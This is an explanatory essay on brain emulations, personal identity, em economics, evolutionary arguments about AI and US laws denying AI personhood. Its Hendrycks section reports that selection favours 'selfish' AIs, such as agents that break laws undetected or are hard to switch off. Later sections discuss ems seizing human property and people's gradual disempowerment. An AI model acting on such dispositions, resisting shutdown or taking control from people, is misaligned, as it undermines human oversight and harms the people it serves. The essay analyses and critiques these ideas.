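On the biological view, held by philosophers such as Eric Olson, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal is alive. On this view, an upload can't be the person whose brain was scanned, however good its memories are, because it isn't an animal. The view fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once an unborn baby with no memories. It has more trouble with transplants. If surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, most people would say that you went with it, but Olson has to say that you stayed in your original body.

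### One accountant, copied twice

Suppose Moira, a tax accountant with a husband and a paid-off house, has her brain scanned on Monday in a process that destroys it. On Tuesday a company starts two copies of her, East and West. Both remember Monday's breakfast, miss her husband and believe they own the house. By the afternoon, East is working on a bakery's tax return while West is on the phone to a lawyer.

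East and West can't both be Moira. If they were, they would be the same person, and that person would be both doing the bakery's taxes and not doing them at the same time. So at most one of them is Moira, but neither has a better claim than the other.

Parfit concluded from cases like this that Moira would be neither East nor West, and that this needn't trouble her. If the company had started only East, she would have survived, according to the psychological theory. Starting West in another building takes nothing away from her relation to East. So she can have everything worth wanting in survival without being the same person as anyone who exists on Tuesday. The philosopher David Lewis preferred to say that two people had shared Moira's body all along and parted on Monday. His view is logically consistent, but it means nobody could have counted the people in her kitchen without knowing what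 she planned to do later. On the biological view, Moira is dead, and East and West are newcomers who wrongly remember being her.

Parfit's answer seems the best advice of these for Moira, but it won't help the lawyer, because there is still only one house, one husband and one accountant's job. Splitting her savings would leave each copy with half of what Moira had. East and West are also about as close as competitors can be, since they have the same skills and want the same clients. In the equations for competing populations, East would hold West back as much as a second West would, and the same is true in reverse.

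Moira's old colleagues now compete with two experienced accountants, and may soon compete with two thousand. The effect on the colleagues' income is the same whether or not any of these accountants is really Moira.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Robin Hanson worked out what might happen next in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" means emulation. His main argument is about how quickly the supply of workers can respond to wages. If accountants' pay doubles today, new accountants arrive only after years of training, and an extra child takes two decades to raise. Adding an em takes only as long as copying a file and finding a computer to run it. As long as the wage is higher than the cost of running a copy, somebody can profit by making another. Each copy adds competition, so the wage falls until it roughly equals that cost.

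Suppose an em and a human do equally good work, but the em costs $2 an hour to run, including the computer and electricity, while the human needs to earn $5 for each hour worked to stay alive. These figures are illustrative, and $2 is nowhere near what an hour of emulation would cost on present hardware.

| Hourly wage | Profit from one more copy | What a human has left after living costs |
|---|---|---|
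| $30 | $28 | $25 |
| $10 | $8 | $5 |
| $5 | $3 | $0 |
| $3 | $1 | −$2 |
| $2 | $0 | −$3 |

At $5 an hour, a human can only just get by, but making another copy is still profitable. The wage therefore keeps falling, and at $2 the human is $3 short for every hour she works. This happens even though most people would refuse to be copied, because copies of one competent accountant who agrees can supply the whole market.

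A human in this economy needs income from something other than work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would earn $4,000 but need $10,000 to live on. If her investments return 5% a year, she needs $120,000 invested to make up the difference, or $200,000 to stop working altogether. Someone with the same skills but no savings would starve unless somebody supported him. Emulation would not make him worse at his job, but it would make owning assets far more important than skill.

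Hanson is optimistic about the owners because he expects enormous growth. He assumes that the em economy would double every month, so an investment that kept pace would grow 4,096-fold in a year, turning $1,000 into about $4 million. Humans own everything to begin with, and in Hanson's account they mostly live in comfortable retirement, far from the em cities. But this describes humans as a group. Many people own almost nothing, so they would have little or nothing to invest.

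The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the book on Econlib and found the growth forecast absurd. He thinks regulations, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Slower growth seems the safer assumption, but it is worse for people with small savings, because a modest pension may not be enough if wages fall quickly and investments grow slowly.

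Ownership also protects people only while others respect it. Hanson hopes that ems will leave human property alone for the same reasons that workers today don't rob pensioners, since workers have ties to pensioners and depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan replies that ems would run so fast that millennia would pass for them in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be about 40% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, although a custom that had lasted fifty generations might well be safer than a new one. Still, it shows that property rights that were stable for centuries of em time might protect humans for only a few months.

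### Caplan's objection

Caplan's deeper complaint is that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but assumes throughout that ems are as human as we are. In the book, Hanson invites readers to imagine their descendants' lives, then describes ems and writes very little about biological humans. Caplan takes "my descendants" to mean the biological ones, and he believes almost everyone else does too. Hanson later similarly called AIs humanity's descendants.

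The objection is fair, but it affects some of the book's arguments more than others. The argument about wages needs only ems that can do the work. East would still take the bakery's business if it had no inner life. Whether ems have inner lives matters much more when Hanson judges whether the em world would be a good one. Billions of ems with interesting jobs and pleasant evenings might be wonderful if they are people, but if they are just machines, the only people in that world are the humans, some of them rich pensioners and some destitute.

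Hanson's predictions about how ems would live also assume that they behave like people. Caplan thinks this assumption fails even if ems are conscious, because employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humanity. They would probably choose humble, obedient workaholics, who are not representative of how ordinary people behave. Such docile ems would be unlikely to strike for more than $2 an hour. They would also be unlikely to rise up against humans, which Caplan finds reassuring.

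How well ems lived would depend partly on whether they could leave. Hanson says poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and argues that employers rarely use pain today because it doesn't motivate skilled workers very well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, and that the Soviet and Nazi systems of slave labour used pain freely on people who couldn't quit. An em whose employer owns both its file and the computer it runs on seems closer to a slave labourer than to a free worker.

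One of Caplan's readers suggested instead keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson replied in the comments that nobody knows of a self-awareness part that could be removed while the rest of the brain kept working. That is a good answer for the first ems, but less convincing for ems that have had thousands of subjective years to experiment on themselves.

### Bostrom on what competition could remove

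Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition among uploads could eliminate much of what makes life worth living, even if nobody wanted that. Humour, music, play and love take time and resources. They may have survived in humans because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies, but uploads that reproduce by copying might get no such benefit. An upload that gave them up could put more of both into copying itself, and its copies would inherit the same habits.

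A small difference in growth rates would be enough for one group of copies to far outnumber another. Suppose that copies of East who only work increase by 10% a month, while copies of West who also sing in a choir increase by 9%. If the two groups start out equal, the workers outnumber the singers by three to one after ten years and by about 240 to one after fifty. The singers are still increasing then, so competition hasn't eliminated them. But once there is no room for more computers and the groups have to bid against each other for the existing ones, the singers will probably lose.

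Bostrom raises a more disturbing possibility, that uploads might replace parts of themselves with specialised programs. East could hand over her arithmetic, then her planning, and then her conversations with clients, whenever a program was cheaper. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind work together, it might disappear along the way. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Uploads that began as human beings could bring this about through a series of sensible business decisions, without any alien mind conquering them.

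None of this is inevitable. Rest and enjoyment may make copies better at their jobs, in which case competition would preserve both. Human clients might also prefer an accountant who laughed to one who never did. Bostrom proposed coordination through a single authority, which he called a singleton. It could tax or restrict copies that sacrificed everything else to multiply, and protect those that lived well. It would have to cover every place where copies could run, because otherwise the least scrupulous would move elsewhere. It would also need to act early, while those who wanted to preserve enjoyment still had most of the power, and a world authority that strong would itself be dangerous.

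### Copyable and uncopyable minds

East has a human childhood, human values and, on Parfit's view, everything about Moira that matters. If she still competes with biological accountants, it is because her operator can make another of her for the price of some computing, not because she is alien. Language models, which need no brain scan and have none of her memories, can also be copied this way, and companies already run thousands of copies of them. Hanson's argument about wages applies to them just as well.

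So the important distinction for work may be between minds that can be copied cheaply and minds that can't be copied, which would put East in the same group as a chatbot and her widower in the other. But East and the chatbot would still compete for chips, and if the chatbot could do the bakery's taxes for $1 an hour, East would be out of work too. Some biological humans would gain, mainly those who owned the computers.

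Good intentions wouldn't remove the competition either. East might remember her old colleagues fondly and refuse to take their clients, but the company could start another copy from Monday's scan and offer it the work before it heard about the problem.

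## Families, firms and states that depend on AI

Moira's copies competed with her colleagues as individuals, but AI more often competes as part of an organisation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If a freelance translator loses a contract to an agency with twelve staff and a language model, she has lost to people and AI working together, rather than to either alone. To say who is competing with whom, we need to know the unit of selection, the thing that varies, reproduces and does better or worse as a whole.

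### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the best-known case that evolution will turn AI against people. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection doesn't require genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it requires only that the members of a population vary, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others.
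2. AIs meet all three conditions. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs. Developers build new systems from the code, data and outputs of old ones. Customers adopt some systems much more than others.
3. Companies and armies are under pressure from their rivals, so they will hand more and more decisions to whichever AIs work best and drop the human checks that slow them down. Those that refuse will fall behind.
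4. This process favours "selfish" AIs, meaning AIs that act in ways that spread them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent whose instructions are not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it. An agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.
5. AIs think faster than people, copy themselves exactly and can change within hours. They will therefore displace people from one role after another, much as an invasive species can displace a native one without attacking it.

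Hendrycks uses web browsers to show that evolution can happen outside biology. Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer for years, but users found it slow and unsafe and moved to browsers such as Chrome. Microsoft eventually based its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread and Internet Explorer's died out, although neither browser had genes or goals.

The first three steps are fairly convincing. The fourth is less certain, because Lo and Zhao's model includes conditions in which selection preserves some helpfulness. The fifth needs an assumption that the other steps don't support. If AIs vary and spread at different rates, some AIs will replace other AIs, but this doesn't imply that AIs will replace humans. Chrome, for example, replaced Internet Explorer without replacing its users. Hendrycks extends the argument to humans by comparing the "fitness"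 of the two groups, as though they were rival members of one population, and by treating automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over people.

The assumption is easier to see in the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is how much of a trait a member of the population has, and *w* is how many successors that member leaves. A bar means an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers differences between members and their successors, such as those caused by a developer editing a model before copying it.

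The equation works for bacteria, web browsers or banks, but whoever uses it must first decide what counts as a member of the population. Depending on that choice, we can work out which AI models will spread, or which firms will, where each firm contains both people and models. Hendrycks's title requires humans and AIs to be separate members of one population. That is a reasonable description of a person and a program that could fill the same job, but a poor one of a hospital whose doctors all use AI. It also fits badly with his third step, where the losers are companies and countries, and AI spreads because the winners use more of it.

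Hendrycks could reply that mixed organisations won't stay mixed. He accepts that groups often make better decisions than individuals, but points out that adding toddlers to a jury wouldn't improve it. The history of chess teams partly supports this reply. But people would then lose their places because firms that dropped them outcompeted firms that kept them, which is different from one species displacing another.

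### How two microbes became one cell

Separate organisms have sometimes joined so completely that they now compete as one. Every animal, plant and fungus is made of complex cells, which keep most of their DNA in a nucleus and get much of their energy from mitochondria. Most researchers think these cells began with an association between two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium.

At first the association was probably loose, and perhaps hostile. Each microbe could live alone and divide at its own pace, so a bacterium that multiplied too quickly might have harmed its partner and still left plenty of descendants. Over time the bacterium began living permanently inside the archaeon, lost most of its genes, and became the mitochondrion. Mitochondria can't survive outside the cell, and when the cell divides, each half takes some with it. A mitochondrion that ruined its cell would normally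 die too, so selection acts mostly on the whole cell. Biologists call this kind of change an evolutionary transition in individuality. Other examples are single cells joining into bodies and solitary insects forming colonies.

Our cells probably arose from more than two microbes. Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* describes evidence that at least two other bacteria contributed, and that giant viruses carried genes between the microbes. It says the process took hundreds of thousands of years, while IRB Barcelona, one of the institutes behind the study, says it took millions.

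In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI might together become a single evolutionary individual. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of their article, which describes an AI system that spreads through the world's institutions without reproducing, learns from people, advises them and probably modifies its own code. People would supply energy and reproduction, and AI would coordinate, as the nucleus does in a cell.

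*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists some early signs of a transition, including AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These signs are evidence that people depend on AI, which is a much weaker claim than that the two are becoming one individual. People have depended on wheat for thousands of years without such a transition.

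Even a completed transition might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes an evolutionary individual from a cognitive one, which would need further kinds of organisation. So a person could presumably be part of an evolutionary individual and still disagree with it about nearly everything.

### Rainey's three routes

The ancient bacterium and its host came from separate lineages, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore asks whether a lineage could form a new individual with something it produced itself.

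Most of a lineage's products, such as tools and languages, have not become independent of it, but a few have, like the contagious cancer of dogs. Rainey also describes laboratory populations of microbes in which mutant cells that could exploit a group ended up helping it to reproduce, much as eggs and sperm do for an animal. So a product that begins as a parasite can become part of how the group reproduces.

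For people and AI to evolve as a unit, their combinations would have to vary, reproduce as combinations and pass on their differences. Rainey describes three ways this might come about, or nearly come about:

| Route | How the AI continues | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI | Developers keep updating a system that does not reproduce | Models that millions of people use and that developers retrain | Any reproduction of the combination |
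| Reproducing AI | AI lineages evolve for themselves and form partnerships with people | Companies that copy and modify models | AIs that reproduce independently, and partners that gain or lose together |
| Inherited AI | Each child receives an AI derived from the parents' | Families that pass on devices, accounts and data | A reliable rule of inheritance, and effects on who has children |

Today's language models are closest to lasting AI. They could still affect human evolution by changing which people do well. In Rainey's extreme case, a society's institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, only the humans would have descendants.

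Partnerships with reproducing AI would be more like the original partnership between the microbes. They would have the same problem, since each lineage could gain by harming the other. Rainey expects that they would need policing, penalties or a choice of partners.

Of the possible routes, Rainey considers inheritance the clearest candidate. Suppose Grace's parents have an AI assistant that has spent fifteen years learning how the family saves money, settles arguments and treats a fever. Grace receives a copy when she is born, and later gives her own altered version to her son. The combination of family and assistant now has descendants that resemble it. If some combinations raise more children than others, natural selection can act on them, even though no one has put AI into human genes. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argued that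 copying algorithms from parents' devices to their children's would be enough on the AI side, and called some transitions of this type "imminently realizable".

That seems too optimistic. Most families rent their assistants from a few companies, which can change them all overnight. Grace's assistant would therefore resemble her neighbours' about as much as her parents'. If every family has the same assistant, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection has nothing to act on. Also, almost no software company keeps a product going for as long as a human generation. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the later paper sets out conditions for a transition and doesn't predict one.

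Firms may be closer than families. They vary and compete, but as Rainey notes, they don't ordinarily reproduce. AI could change that. Suppose a dentist runs a successful practice with a system that holds its prices, training methods and hiring rules. An investor could copy the system to another town and recruit new staff, and the new practice would resemble the old one because it inherited the system. Fast-food chains have long done something similar with manuals, but copying an AI system might also copy much of the dentist's judgement. Rainey expects such firms to hire, train and keep people according to how well they follow the system's routines.

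Human groups may already be units of this kind. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that closed groups with their own culture have formed "socionts", a primitive sort of higher organism, for at least half a million years. If they are right, AI would be joining an individual that already exists. But the idea is speculative, and people move between groups far more easily than mitochondria move between cells.

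None of these routes guarantees humans a good position. When the microbes merged, the archaeon's side became the centre of control and the bacterium became mitochondria, which supply the cell's power. Rainey warns that humans could end up as the mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is calmer, saying in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement that such a transformation would not be "necessarily threatening" because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But stability would be little consolation to people who lost their autonomy, because they have wishes that could be ignored and, as far as anyone knows, mitochondria do not.

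### Two states and the share they leave to people

Competition could also reduce people's role without any evolutionary transition. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and might take over the first.

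For example, suppose two states, Alder and Birch, have equal populations and each starts with productive capacity worth 100. Capacity earns 10% a year. Alder spends 30% of its income on its people and reinvests the rest, so its capacity grows by 7% a year. Birch spends 10%, so its capacity grows by 9%.

| Year | Alder's capacity | Birch's capacity | Alder's spending on people | Birch's spending on people |
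|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 761 | 1,327 | 23 | 13 |
| 60 | 5,795 | 17,603 | 174 | 176 |
| 100 | 86,772 | 552,904 | 2,603 | 5,529 |

At the start, the two states together spend 20% of their income on people. In the first year Cov(w, z) is −0.001 and average growth w̄ is 1.08, so the share falls by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. After a century it is 12.7%. Neither state has changed its policy, so the whole fall comes from Birch's growing share of their combined income. The competition is between the two states, each of which includes both humans and AIs.

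After sixty years, Birch also spends more on its people than Alder does, because it has so much more to spend. But growth at this rate can't continue forever, and once both states need the same land or energy, Birch can outbid Alder or invade it. Birch's people also have no way to insist on their 10%. If a third state appeared that spent only 1% on its people, Birch's government would have a reason to cut its own people's share, and they couldn't respond by going on strike, because they do no work.

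*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) chiefly warns that people could lose influence over economies and governments that no longer need them. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, funds the state and fights its wars, people lose this second kind of influence, and their votes may become easier to ignore.

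Kulveit and colleagues apply the same argument to culture, where AI could produce more and more of what people read and watch. They think losses in one area would worsen losses in another, since a company that needs few workers might use its wealth to influence both politics and the news. Eventually people could lose their influence for good without any AI planning it. For example, a shipping company may replace its clerks only to keep up with a competitor.

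This doesn't require AI to form a side or to want power. Birch would outgrow Alder even if every model in Birch preferred people to other models. Scientific American points out that humans do want to dominate, and that this desire could be a large part of what they contribute to a partnership with machines.

The article recommends that people keep an economic role. This is difficult because employing people to do work that AI does more cheaply is another form of spending on people, and Alder would fall behind Birch by doing it. If both states agreed to leave the same share to people, neither would gain on the other.

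### Resistance and recovery

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios are far too passive. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. Real societies have conflicts, and their members notice what is happening to them. People can also act on a prediction before it comes true, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does.

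This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, because Birch's people probably would not watch their influence disappear for sixty years without organising. But opposition works best while the people organising still have something to withhold. Clerks can strike while the shipping company still needs them. If most people react only after AI has replaced them, they may be angry but have very little leverage. The objection therefore gives people more reason to act early than to relax.

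*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and also have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence alone is not enough. Patients let surgeons make decisions for them, as voters do with ministers, but both can choose someone else.

By this test, whether Birch's people could still raise their share to 15% matters more than how much of Birch's work AI does. If they could raise it through an election, and the government would obey, they depend on AI but are still in charge. If they keep the vote but every party relies on the same AI advisers and no official could carry out a different policy, the vote may be a formality. The two cases could look the same until somebody tried to change something.

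### Korinek's model of humans and machines

The economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, models this kind of competition by putting humans and machines in one category, "entities", *i* ∈ {h, m, …}, where h stands for humans and m for machines. Standard economics instead treats humans as agents, who consume goods and supply labour according to their preferences, and machines as objects, which absorb investment and supply capital. In Korinek's model, an entity of type *i* absorbs expenditure *x*ᵢ, which maintains it, improves it or makes more of it, and supplies services *ℓ*ᵢ in return. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes both humans and machines as needing scarce resources to survive, such as food for humans and electricity for machines.

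Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, describes types of entity that can multiply as long as they earn more than they cost to run. Robin Hanson's emulations multiply in the same way, but Korinek's version needs no human minds in the computers. If land and energy are limited, upkeep becomes more expensive as numbers rise, and types that can't cover the cost decline in number unless somebody supports them. Korinek calls this contest a "Malthusian race", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to grow until food becomes scarce.

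Korinek also sets out to show that a "machine-only" economy is feasible, which would challenge the common reassurance that companies will always need human customers. Machines could mine metal for factories that make chips for the machines that run the mines. If machines use all the output as well as produce it, no step in that loop requires a person to buy anything.

In the model, humans and machines don't have to be enemies. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that they live "in symbiosis" and evolve together, and if they make each other more productive, both can increase. But being human gives a person no special protection in the race, because AI-enhanced people could outbid her just as machines could, leaving her unable to earn enough to eat. Korinek expected "AI-enhanced elites or autonomous machines" to dominate the labour market this century, and thought that without corrective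 action life would become unlivable for most people.

As in Hanson's economy, much depends on who owns the machines, a question that Korinek's model also covers. The model describes a growing population of machines, but for now that growth is usually the growth of a company. The company's owners can spend its earnings on more machines, but they can also use them to feed people whose work nobody wants. Ownership could divide even a single family. If data centres bid up the price of electricity, a retired couple with shares in a power company would gain, while their grandson would pay more to heat his flat.

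## Laws that separate humans from AI

Only a legal person can own shares in a power company or a data centre. A legal person is anything the law treats as having rights and duties, which in the United States includes companies, cities and ships. Several states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person.

### Idaho, Utah and Ohio

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, and it was still in force in 2026. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". A second sentence protects corporations, cities and other bodies that Idaho recognised as legal persons before 1 July 2022. The law defines neither AI nor personhood.

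The main concern behind the bill was animals, not AI. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the farm industry brought the issue to the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, because it feared legal personhood for animals. Nichols's first draft covered "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exceptions, which included humans and arguably corporations, so she produced a corrected version within a week.

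Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven categories of things, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The law defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", but it doesn't define AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, challenged the law in January 2025. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) described the challenge as still pending a year later.

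The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* is much more detailed. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. It defines a person as a natural person or any entity with legal personhood under state law, but excludes AI systems. The bill declares AI nonsentient for all legal purposes. It forbids AI systems to marry, own property, bear liability or serve as a company's officer, director or manager, and it makes the owner or user responsible for harm an AI causes. The bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the session ends at the end of the year.

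Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026 that excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in its statutes. The House vote was 93 to 2, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that nearly all of the state's attempts to regulate AI had failed. North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, as Liebman points out, though The Regulatory Review counts the state among those with one. The original bill would have denied personhood to corporations as well as AI.

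### Four beings under three texts

The table shows how the two laws and the Ohio bill would probably treat four beings that don't fit neatly on one side.

| | Idaho | Utah | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whose implant uses AI | Person | Person | Person, but may answer for the implant's mistakes |
| Brain emulation | Unclear | Unclear | Not a person |
| AI agent acting for someone | Not a person | Not a person | Not a person, and its owner or user is responsible |
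| Company run mostly by AI | Person | Person | Person, if humans hold the offices |

Ohio's bill is hard to apply even to the patient, though nobody doubts that she is human. Suppose she speaks through an implant, and its software picks a wrong word that ruins a neighbour's reputation. Under the bill, harm from an AI is the responsibility of the "owner or user who directed or employed" it, which includes her as a user. She could share the blame with the manufacturer if the implant was defective. The bill also attributes anything an AI generates to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". If she dictates a memoir through the implant, she and the company could both claim the royalties, because the company developed the AI and she operates it.

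These laws would be a bigger problem for Ruth, the bus driver whose surgeons eventually replaced her whole brain with electronics. Utah's definition might still cover her, because she was born a member of *Homo sapiens*, but Ohio's definition of AI has no exception for a machine that used to be a natural person.

Idaho's law forbids granting personhood to AI. East, one of the two emulations of Moira the accountant, could reply that she isn't asking for a grant, because she has been a person since Moira was born. Utah's law blocks this argument because it also forbids recognizing AI as a person. A Utah court would still have to decide whether an emulation is AI, which the law leaves undefined, or an inanimate object. The last item on Utah's list, any other nonhuman "member of a taxonomic domain", wouldn't cover an emulation, because domains are the broadest groups in biology and software doesn't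 belong to one.

Ohio's bill almost certainly covers East. She would not be married to Moira's husband and could not own the house, and her earnings would belong to whoever ran her. Officials could not treat her as conscious, whatever the evidence. The rule is clear, but it is terrible if emulations can suffer, because East would have less protection from cruelty than a pet cat.

An AI agent can buy concert tickets without being a legal person. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract for whoever is using it. Liability is harder to settle when an agent does something nobody asked for, such as breaking into another company's computers. The Idaho and Utah laws don't specify who pays for the damage, so judges would have to rely on ordinary liability law. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user pay, but it defines "owner"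 as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. That could include both the concert-goer and the company that built her agent. The bill also defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but doesn't use the term anywhere else.

The laws are weakest on companies. Utah's law does not change corporate personhood, so a Utah company could let an AI make every decision and still own land and sue people, even though the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". Idaho's exception for bodies recognised before July 2022 probably refers to types of organisation, though someone could read it as protecting only the companies that existed then. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood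 of corporations that AI operates.

Ohio's bill addresses the problem by voiding the appointment of any AI director. But a company could comply by appointing a human who signs whatever the AI recommends. The bill even makes it harder to hold the people behind such a company liable. Someone harmed by a subsidiary's breach of the rules could pursue the parent company only by proving abuse, such as the parent deliberately leaving the subsidiary too little money to pay damages.

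### Proving that a user is human

A court can hear witnesses about who or what is in front of it, but a ticket site with a million visitors needs something quicker. Proof-of-personhood systems try to show that an account belongs to a real human, and to only one. World ID, from a company that Sam Altman and Alex Blania founded before Merge Labs, works roughly like this:

1. A person looks into the Orb, a metal sphere with cameras. It photographs their face and eyes and checks that they are alive rather than a picture or a mask.
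2. Software converts the patterns in their irises, the coloured parts of the eyes, into a numerical code.
3. The system compares the code with those of everyone who has already enrolled, and rejects the person if it finds a match.
4. If there is no match, the system registers a public identifier. The secret key that goes with it stays on the person's phone.
5. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds one of the registered keys without revealing which. It also sends a code that is always the same for that person on that site, so nobody can pose as two people there.

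The system measures eyes and certifies only that someone with those eyes once enrolled, not the person's name or whether the same person is now holding the phone. An AI agent can't enrol, but a verified person can let an agent use her proof, and World's developers have promoted this use. The ticket site can then confirm that a human is behind the agent, and it could limit her to four tickets, however many agents she sends.

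This is a sensible way to deal with agents, because the site mostly cares how many people are buying. But the proof doesn't show that she approved a particular purchase, and it hides her name. If her agent cheated other buyers, the site could block her but wouldn't know whom to sue. Holding her responsible would require a record of what she authorised and a way to identify her.

The system would also classify the other beings differently than the three texts do. The patient with an implant would pass, unless she had lost her eyes. A company couldn't enrol, though all its employees could. East has no irises to scan. But if Moira enrolled before her brain was scanned and left her phone behind, East and West could both use the phone, and a website would count them as one person.

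### The case for a firm line

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to a Vatican meeting on AI on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) gave two reasons for refusing AI legal personhood. First, quoting his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said that AI has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, and doesn't know from the inside what love or responsibility means. Second, he said that granting AI rights or personhood could make it harder to see which humans are responsible, and that injured people might face only "a faceless entity" (English wording as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

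The second reason would still matter if the first were wrong. Suppose a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian. If the robot were a legal person, its maker might tell the pedestrian to sue the robot, which owns nothing. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry about companies evading responsibility in this way.

However, recognising someone as a person doesn't usually excuse everyone else from responsibility. Employees are people, yet their employers are often liable for what they do at work. And companies can already avoid liability by setting up subsidiaries with no money. Denying AI personhood doesn't by itself make anyone pay, which is why the Idaho and Utah laws would do little for the pedestrian. The Pope's argument supports rules like Ohio's, which name someone to hold responsible, better than it supports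 a ban on AI personhood alone.

Voting is a better reason for a firm legal distinction between humans and AI. Liebman notes the danger of giving political rights to billions of new entities that companies or governments control. If each copy of Moira had a vote, a company could start two thousand more copies the week before an election. This would be a problem even if every copy were conscious and voted sincerely.

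A firm line is also easier to apply. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, argues in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. A judge can reach the right result for today's ticket agents by treating them as tools, without hearing evidence about consciousness.

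### The case for sentience or capacity

The main argument for other criteria is that AI might stop being comparable to a hammer. As Liebman describes it, the ethical case for AI personhood is that an AI's suffering would matter morally if it had experiences of its own. A practical case is based on what an AI can do. For example, an AI that managed money well might make a good trustee, and one that owned assets could pay for the harm it caused.

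In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects to laws that settle the question permanently. In a survey Rost cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost doesn't think this calls for precautionary laws. That seems too relaxed, since even a one-in-four chance of creating huge numbers of beings that can suffer is worth preparing for. Rost's proposals are modest: a ban could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a major finding by a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, could trigger a review.

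Review would make little difference to legislators whose reasons aren't scientific. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor of Ohio's bill answered "imago dei". This is the belief that humans bear God's image, and no discovery about machines could count against it.

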